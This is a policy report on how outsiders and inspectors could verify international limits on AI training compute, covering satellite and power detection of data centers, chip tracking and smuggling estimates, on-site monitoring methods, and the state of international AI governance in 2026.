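Inspection reports contain information that an attacker can use, such as where a country keeps its enriched uranium. Since it was attacked in June 2025, Iran has had a strong military reason to withhold that information, whether or not it wants a bomb. Uncertainty about the uranium also gives Iran something to bargain with. North Korea, which expelled inspectors and then tested a nuclear weapon, has not suffered a comparable attack.

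However, refusing inspectors does not reliably protect a state from attack. Iran had kept them out of its bombed sites for eight months when the second war began, and Israel bombed Syria's undeclared reactor at Dair Alzour. Shutting out inspectors may even make an attack more likely, because a state's enemies then have to plan for the worst.

Since 2025, fear of attack explains Iran's behavior better than hope of sanctions relief does. The IAEA can do little to reduce that fear. It can promise a government that honest answers will close an investigation, as it did for Syria's new government in 2026, but it can't promise that another state won't bomb the places its inspectors visit.

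## What outsiders can detect of a state's AI computing

Satellite images could show vehicles at the mouth of Iran's tunnels but not what they were carrying. AI computing is similarly hard to observe because the chips are indoors and a training run produces a computer file. An investigating body that a state refused to admit would have to rely on trade records, heat, electricity use and people who had left. How much these reveal depends mainly on the size of the site, which depends on the limit in the agreement.

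### How large a site a training run needs

The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but in practice a chip reaches only a fraction of its top speed, called its utilization. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each.

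| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power | H100-equivalents, 8-bit | Power with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 0.4 MW | 160 | 0.09 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 4 MW | 1,600 | 0.9 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 42 MW | 16,000 | 9 MW |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 420 MW | 160,000 | 85 MW |

The last two columns update the estimate. According to *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization Epoch AI tracks data centers, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit numbers behind the 10<sup>15</sup> figure, so about half as many chips are needed. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that does this work as fast as one H100.

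Newer chips also need less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. That would cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. The last column uses the 2028 figure and adds 20 percent for cooling and other overheads.

A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on H100s would fill almost three of the buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each of which Epoch AI puts at 147 MW. A site that large would cost about $13 billion, based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. The site for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost around $125 million, which many companies could afford.

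A state could also use fewer chips for longer. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs only about 7,900 H100s and 10 MW if it is spread over a year instead of 90 days.

### Counting the chips

The most useful records are probably outside the state under investigation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all the processors, three firms supply the specialized memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If these companies and their governments cooperated, an investigating body could count chips as they left the factory, without help from the state under investigation. It could then subtract the chips it had found and those that owners had scrapped to estimate how many were unaccounted for, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium.

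Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million. If those were all as powerful as H100s, they could carry out three training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at once. The number of untraced chips limits how large a hidden site could be but does not show where it is. The chips almost certainly belong to many owners, but the count alone cannot rule out a large secret project.

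The count becomes much less certain when buyers hide their purchases. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

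The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. The total would be about 375,000 if these were 80 percent of it, or 3 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It makes a separate estimate from the number of Chinese resellers and their likely sales, and the two results overlap. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

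Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own check of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The gap alone does not show that any of these chips reached China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

Export records also miss the chips a country makes for itself, as China does. An outside body could estimate production from the machines and memory that a factory imports, but it would also need to know how many of the chips work, which the factory would keep secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that its title question remains unanswered, even though many analysts have an interest in answering it. A state can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling figures leave out Chinese customers' use of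 foreign data centers, which is generally legal.

Scher and Thiergart still recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and a violator could spread the work over many buildings. This seems right for chips not yet made, but tracking is less helpful for the millions already sold, since an agreement would start with an incomplete list of where they are.

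### Satellite and infrared images

A large data center looks different from a warehouse. Epoch AI searches for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also helps show how much computing a building can hold, since almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and fans, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

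The method works badly when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment or can't see it. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so it first estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts already knew where to look in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder of a data center announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. Analysts also knew the location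 of a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines, although the AI company xAI had permission for 15.

Finding a site from scratch is harder, especially if it is small. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one in the sample above 10 MW and missed all those below. A data center of 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, fits into about 2,000 square metres but has cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. A 1 MW data center can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

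Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the test measured how often the program recognized data centers that nobody had tried to disguise. A government could put chips inside an existing factory, where large cooling equipment would not look strange. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

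Infrared images help show whether a building is in use. In March 2026 SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, examined a 50 MW data center in Vineland whose cooling equipment was fully installed. The operator had reported a start date of October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded from the heat that the data center was not yet operating. SynMax was describing its own product, though the method is sensible. A satellite launched that month can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to FAS, fine enough to separate buildings. But a warm roof shows only that machines are running, because chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

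### Electricity, suppliers and public records

Unlike most offices and shops, data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. An unusual 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a building, but not enough to identify what is inside.

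A government that keeps inspectors out can also forbid the electricity company to share its records. Outsiders might still see a new substation or power line from above. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in the grid's records at all.

Companies that supply data centers, particularly foreign companies, are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers use many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents could reveal hidden sites. Cooling equipment is weak evidence by itself because so many buildings need it. The equipment that connects thousands of chips at high speed is probably stronger evidence, since ordinary buildings don't need it. A large order of both to an address with no known data center would justify further investigation. Investigators would not find such orders if the state made the equipment itself.

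A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests searching public information for warning signs, the way banks look for money laundering. These signs could include new shell companies, server orders split among several buyers, requests for large grid connections, and job advertisements for data center staff. Each has innocent explanations, so the signs are useful when several appear at the same place.

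Public records are most useful for finding AI computing in open countries. Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi after reading about them in the *New York Times*, and it often finds addresses and generator numbers in local permits. Its database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites are in the United States. Most of the remaining computing power is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, not because it is secret. Still, a state that censors its press and does not publish permits would be much harder to study than these results suggest.

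### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

An engineer who worked on a training run can describe its purpose, size and dates, which satellites cannot observe. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because they can help check many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models. A large project needs many people to build the site, maintain the chips and write the software, and some of them may travel or emigrate.

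A government can reduce the risk that staff will reveal a project by using fewer people, forbidding them to travel or threatening their families. Smaller sites also have fewer staff. A witness may know only part of the project, since someone who replaces broken chips does not need to know what the chips are computing. Documents or computer logs would help, but an investigating body would have to authenticate them, which the OPCW could not do for recordings said to be of a Syrian helicopter pilot.

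Intelligence services can intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into computer networks, so they may be the only outsiders able to see what a state's AI chips are doing. An investigating body can check some of what they provide. If a government passes on the location of a suspected site, for example, the body can buy its own satellite images. It has no similar way to check an intercepted conversation, and the government may refuse to explain how the conversation was intercepted.

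The source of the intelligence would also have an interest in the result, because the governments best able to spy on a Chinese or American project are that country's rivals. Intelligence led inspectors to Iraq's calutrons in 1991, but it was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. It is most useful for deciding where to look, and much less reliable as the only basis for a finding.

### The threshold decides what outsiders can see

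Proposed agreements set very different limits on training runs. Of the four proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would prohibit runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, one above 10<sup>25</sup> and one above 10<sup>24</sup>.

A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP needs 160,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents, and a state would struggle to hide that many in one place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the strictest of the four proposals, describes data centers with more than 100,000 of these chips as hard to hide. Outsiders would probably find an ordinary data center built for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but might miss a disguised one. A site for a 10<sup>25</sup> run is below the 10 MW line, and the hardware for a 10<sup>24</sup> run would fit into a few shipping containers.

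The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to check from abroad. The 2025 proposal would address this by moving chips into monitored sites, which requires the state's cooperation. It describes undeclared chips as a significant remaining challenge, but says that using them to reach the level it prohibits would be somewhat impractical.

More efficient chips make detection harder because satellites detect heat rather than operations. On the newer chips in the table, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 9 MW, just below the threshold, while the same run on H100s needs four times the threshold.

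A state could also divide a run among several sites. Clark (2025) described a Google DeepMind method that reduced the data the sites must exchange by a factor of about 100. The researchers tested it on models with billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so this does not prove it would work as well for the largest runs. But Scher and Thiergart already expected that groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together. Ten sites, each with 3,200 H100s and using only 4 MW, could carry out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

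Dividing the run among more sites would give outsiders more sites to find. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, and the chances were independent, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). In practice the chances would not be independent, because a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others. Even if outsiders found a single 4 MW site, it would not look like part of a forbidden project.

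### Why visibility falls over time

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Looking at language models from 2012 to 2023, RAND reports that the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that needs *C* operations today would need

*C* × 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>

after *t* months. The requirement falls by a factor of ten in about 27 months. A capability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations and 320,000 H100s today would take 32,000 in a little over two years, and 3,200 in about four and a half. A site that satellites could hardly miss would by then be too small for them to recognize, even if chips did not improve at all.

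Members of an agreement could lower the threshold to keep up with these gains, but that would not make the smaller sites easier to find. The gains may not continue at their past rate, especially if an agreement stopped the large experiments through which developers discover better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the decline.

The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink as a pause in AI development continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that pause development while their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it could use many more chips. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but the reasoning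 is sound. If outsiders need six months to interpret evidence of a secret project, they could be in time at the start of a pause but too late two years into it.

### A data center is not proof of a training run

Outside evidence can often support the claim that a large computing site exists. If satellite images show the cooling equipment, infrared shows heat, and suppliers confirm they delivered the parts, few other explanations remain. An investigating body could reasonably report this finding without entering the country.

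Outsiders can also estimate how large a training run a site could complete. At 40 percent utilization, the Omaha site's 199,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 73 days. A site with 1,000 would need 40 years. Outside evidence can therefore sometimes rule out a very large run at a particular building, provided the run was not split across several buildings.

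But the Omaha site could instead spend those 73 days serving customers or training many smaller models, and it would look much the same from above. Epoch AI often can't establish which company is using a data center, even in the United States. A state could also add undeclared chips to a declared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how they could sit in ordinary or secret server rooms, where they could not be told apart from the declared chips in satellite images.

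If a state released a model that seemed to require far more computing than the state had declared, outsiders would have reason to suspect a forbidden training run. ChinaTalk uses a related method, estimating China's computing power from what its companies need to train and serve their models. But a surprisingly capable model could also come from a better training method, and a state that broke the agreement could keep its model secret.

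An investigating body could seldom show that a forbidden run took place without a well-placed witness or intercepted records. It would normally need evidence from inside the data center.

An agreement could require states to declare every data center above a certain size, whatever its use. Failing to declare one would then be a violation, even if the state said it was only forecasting the weather there. Outsiders could prove the violation without knowing what the chips had computed.

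## What inspectors must see to verify an AI training run

Inspectors could not tell what a data center's chips have been doing just by visiting, because the racks look the same whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The inspectors would have to establish how many chips the site has, whether anyone has moved or altered them, and what the chips have computed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other things a state might have to show, such as the results of safety tests and how people use the finished system.

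Baker and colleagues add that when a state declares its work, inspectors must check whether the resulting model meets the agreement's rules. Inspectors can do some of the search for undeclared sites from a distance, but the other checks mostly need the host's cooperation.

### Accounting for chip time

The basic check on a known site is another subtraction:

unexplained chip time = number of chips × hours available − chip time spent on verified work

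A site with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip in the earlier estimates, would have 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use about 32 percent of them, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> about 3 percent. Inspectors would have to account for at least 68 percent of the chip-hours to rule out the larger run, and almost 97 percent to rule out the smaller one. For the smaller run, even ordinary idle time could hide a violation unless inspectors can show that the chips really were idle.

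Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They think each could eventually be enough to verify an agreement, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Both sides must trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
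| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the trusted computers do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
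| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties find the results hard to check |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers of verification until research and testing have made substantial progress. Interviews still require the host to let staff speak freely, which was a problem in Iraq. If the host stops cooperating, inspectors lose access to staff inside the country but can still talk to people who have left.

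### Counting, sealing and watching the chips

Physical inspection is the method closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting a declared site, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their work, released a plain-language version in 2026. According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors could also examine chips for tampering, and states could start almost immediately.

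Seals can show whether someone has opened a cabinet between visits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclosures that disable the chip inside when someone opens them. But attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, and a state could practise on copies in secret. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards must watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

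If the host sends the inspectors away, their chip count starts to go out of date that day. They would know how many chips had been there, much as the IAEA knows how much uranium Iran had in June 2025, but not where the chips went next.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but an attacker who extracts the key can use another machine to reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think current chips need better protection against this.

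### Measuring electricity

The electrical current a chip draws changes with the work it is doing. In each step of training, the chip runs data through the model, calculates how to change the model's parameters, and updates them. Running a finished model, called inference, involves only the first of these operations. The parameter update in particular leaves a recognizable pattern in the current.

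Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature, to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy was lower for the hardest disguised runs, and the method assumes hardware that prevents the operator from falsifying the readings.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped an external probe to a chip's power supply. They told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, but on only one chip. They think inspectors would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

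In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded permitted work and then had a monitor flag anything that looked different. On a test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is a good result, but it comes from a single chip running a small model. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 an hour. They could choose to respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together. A large training run should cause this, but Kimpson's experiment did not test it. The method also depends on honest initial recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

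Power readings are less informative about how much work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that in the worst case a power meter alone could not exclude hidden computing equal to 116 percent of a chip's declared capacity, but that extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, could reduce this to about 6 percent. If the lower figure held for the site of 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would still be possible, but not one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

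The inspectors' meters have to stay connected. If the host removes them, inspectors keep the old readings but learn nothing about later work.

### Recording the data that leaves the site

Inspectors can also use hashes to monitor a site's cables without reading the data passing through them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator can therefore give inspectors hashes of its records without revealing the records, and cannot later change the records undetected.

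Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would do this for all the data entering and leaving a data center. The wider checking process would work as follows:

1. The device hashes the traffic on every cable to the outside.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility.
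4. Computers there re-run the declared work and check that it produces the same traffic.

If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. If only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The method is therefore best for violations that affect many records.

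Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. So far it is only a design. It would make the results of a secret training run harder to get out, but would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

Taps between the chips would let inspectors observe the training more directly. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about how to split the optical signals and manufacture enough equipment, and proposes a first demonstration at a site that only does inference. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on one rack of Nvidia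 H200 chips.

A simpler measure is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers, but would be too slow for the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. If each exchange is two terabytes (two bytes for each of a trillion parameters), a link that carries 100,000 pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, would need 58 days to send it. A training method that cut the traffic by a factor of 100 would reduce this to 14 hours. That is still very slow, but better methods could eventually make the limit too loose to prevent such training.

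If the host switches off the monitoring devices, the inspectors will notice because the hashes stop arriving. If an employee later smuggles out a record, the inspectors can still check it against the hashes they already have to confirm that it is the one the operator stored.

### Re-running part of a training run

A hash shows that the operator has not changed a record since hashing it, but the record could have been false from the start. Inspectors can test the record by repeating part of the training. During a run, the operator regularly saves the model's parameters in a file called a checkpoint. Inspectors choose two successive checkpoints at random, rerun the training from the earlier one with the recorded data and code, and check whether the result matches the later one.

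If a run has 10,000 such intervals and 3 percent of them are false, inspectors who re-run 100 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false interval. This takes 1 percent of the original computing, but for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations that is 10<sup>25</sup>, which would occupy 3,200 H100s for 90 days. The inspectors' own data center would be large enough for a training run that the strictest proposed agreement would prohibit.

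Even when an operator is honest, a re-run also seldom matches the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and the small differences accumulate over millions of steps. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of error, and an operator might hide a violation within it.

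*OPEN-1B* (2026) removed the margin by making every operation in a training run exactly reproducible. Its developers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step, even on an ordinary computer. However, the most important calculations ran several times slower than in a standard system. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is hard to use in training systems optimized for speed, and the paper proposes a method that tolerates small differences.

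In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs. They report that the method added very little work for the developer in tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest models are far bigger, so these results are encouraging but don't prove that the method would work for them.

Re-running can show that the declared training took place as recorded, but not that the same site did no other training, so inspectors still need the count of chip time. They also need to work quickly, because if they discover a violation months later, the state may already have copied the model and put it to use.

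This method requires a lot of cooperation, since the operator must let inspectors check its data, code and checkpoints. If the operator stops cooperating, inspectors can't test any more records.

### Chips that report on themselves

Some chips can already sign a report of the software they have loaded. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs a report of the hashes. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.

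The signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. In a dispute with the United States, China would have reason to doubt Nvidia's certificates. According to Cankaya, no one yet knows how to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would sign claims about the chip's work and could enforce rules on it. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rated the checking of chips' training logs as still needing research and development.

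Chips with built-in controls could also limit what a host gains by withdrawing. A chip could require signed approval from every party before it begins a large training run, so a host that withdrew could not start another on those chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no prototype exists, and designers have not settled what happens when one party fails to respond. Many governments would also refuse to give a rival that much control over their computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

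### A data center that both sides trust

Re-running works only if the operator can bring its model somewhere safe and the inspectors can trust the result. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified and that can run the checks without exposing private data.

In Cankaya's version, the computers have no connection to the outside. Several different machines repeat the same calculation, and each side compares the results on hardware it made itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the records match, leaves the building. The machines then wipe their memory.

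Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the building unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the operator could prove it followed a rule without showing anyone the model. According to *OVIG*, these proofs currently require too much computation for routine training of large models.

A mismatch in the results might mean that the operator cheated, but a faulty chip or a software bug could also cause one. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every error as a violation, but that a state could pass off real violations as errors if inspectors were too forgiving. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of further checks to find the cause of a mismatch.

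The trusted data center works only as long as the host brings data to it, because inspectors otherwise have nothing there to check.

### Why proof and secrets are hard to separate

A state often wants to hide the information that would prove its compliance. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that an inspector who learns how a site's chips are connected and how busy they are could also learn how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. The inspector might also learn how a leading company organizes its training.

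Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is doing the same. But that access can also reveal the inspected state's weaknesses, which the other state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating is also too dangerous to allow, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

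The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A large data center is also easy to see, but its computers can do either permitted or forbidden work, and it too may be full of trade secrets.

Daley argues that better analysis can make this problem worse, even though it could let inspectors learn more from less intrusive data. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a site's records may also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how often its chips fail. A state also has to consider what future software could extract from the data it hands over now, so it may provide less. Its rival then becomes less certain and demands more intrusive checks, which makes the state more worried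 about spying.

Daley's argument is convincing for raw data, such as power readings, but weaker for a check that produces only a yes or no. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The methods above partly support this, since inspectors would hold hashes they can't read and receive only agreed answers from the trusted data center. Software could not reconstruct a model from a yes-or-no answer, although a long series of answers might still show how often a laboratory trains models.

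Daley also supports separating the evidence inspectors need from the secrets a state wants to protect, which he calls "filterability", but he says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a state. Some facts can't be withheld from inspectors, such as how many chips a state has and where they are, because the agreement is meant to check them. After the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, a government could reasonably fear that an attacker would use a list of its largest data centers to choose targets.

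Even with better tools, governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to help tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, in which opponents of an agreement treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

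### What inspectors could establish now

Scher and Thiergart divide their assessment into three goals. They wrote it in 2024, but most of it still holds:

| Goal | Available now or soon | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Locate AI chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Show that known chips are not doing a large training run | Slow data links, with small changes to existing technology | Trusted data centers for re-running work, and secure processors beside the chips |
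| Show that evaluators tested the real model | Basic versions of chips that prove what software they run | Chips secure enough to resist a state, and better tests |

With full access, inspectors could already count the chips at a declared site, identify their type, and calculate the largest training run the site could have completed in a given time. They could also check samples of a particular run if the operator showed them its code, data and checkpoints. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. But few governments would give a rival that much access to their best models.

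Inspectors can't yet show, while keeping the operator's secrets, that a large site ran only its declared work. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is plausible, since they make pessimistic assumptions about how easily states could cheat. However, the electrical tests so far have mostly involved single chips or small groups. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* also cites an assessment that testing against deliberate cheating is among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid, a startup, is running an 18-month project to do more of this testing, in which a government-funded team attacks the equipment.

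The equipment installed at known sites can't detect training at a site inspectors don't know about. In an online discussion of his design, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agrees that it does not cover secret data centers and says the solutions are probably more political than technical. A limit on computing also can't prevent a state from finding a better training method and producing a dangerous model within the limit.

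Inspectors would also struggle to prove that a state had deleted a model it had trained before they arrived. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Iraq could not prove that it had poured away its anthrax, and deleting a file leaves even less evidence than pouring away anthrax.

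## Whether an ILO-type inquiry could police an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no international agreement gives an outside body the right to inspect how a state develops AI, so an inquiry like the ILO's would have no treaty to enforce. The questions are therefore what governments could write into a new treaty and whether it would still work against a member that refused to cooperate.

### What exists in December 2026

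The European Union's AI Act comes closest. The European Commission can require a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to provide information and open the model to evaluation, and can fine the company if it refuses. But this power only covers companies that want European customers, not military systems or a government that trains a model elsewhere and keeps it secret.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel reviews existing research and reports on it every year. It can't hear complaints, demand a laboratory's records or enter a data center, and its mandate excludes military AI. An inspectorate could still use the panel's work, for example on how much computing power a dangerous capability requires.

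In September 2026 the United States and China discussed AI as part of trade talks. Chinese officials called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), though officials had also met on the subject in Geneva in 2024. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentions limits or inspections.

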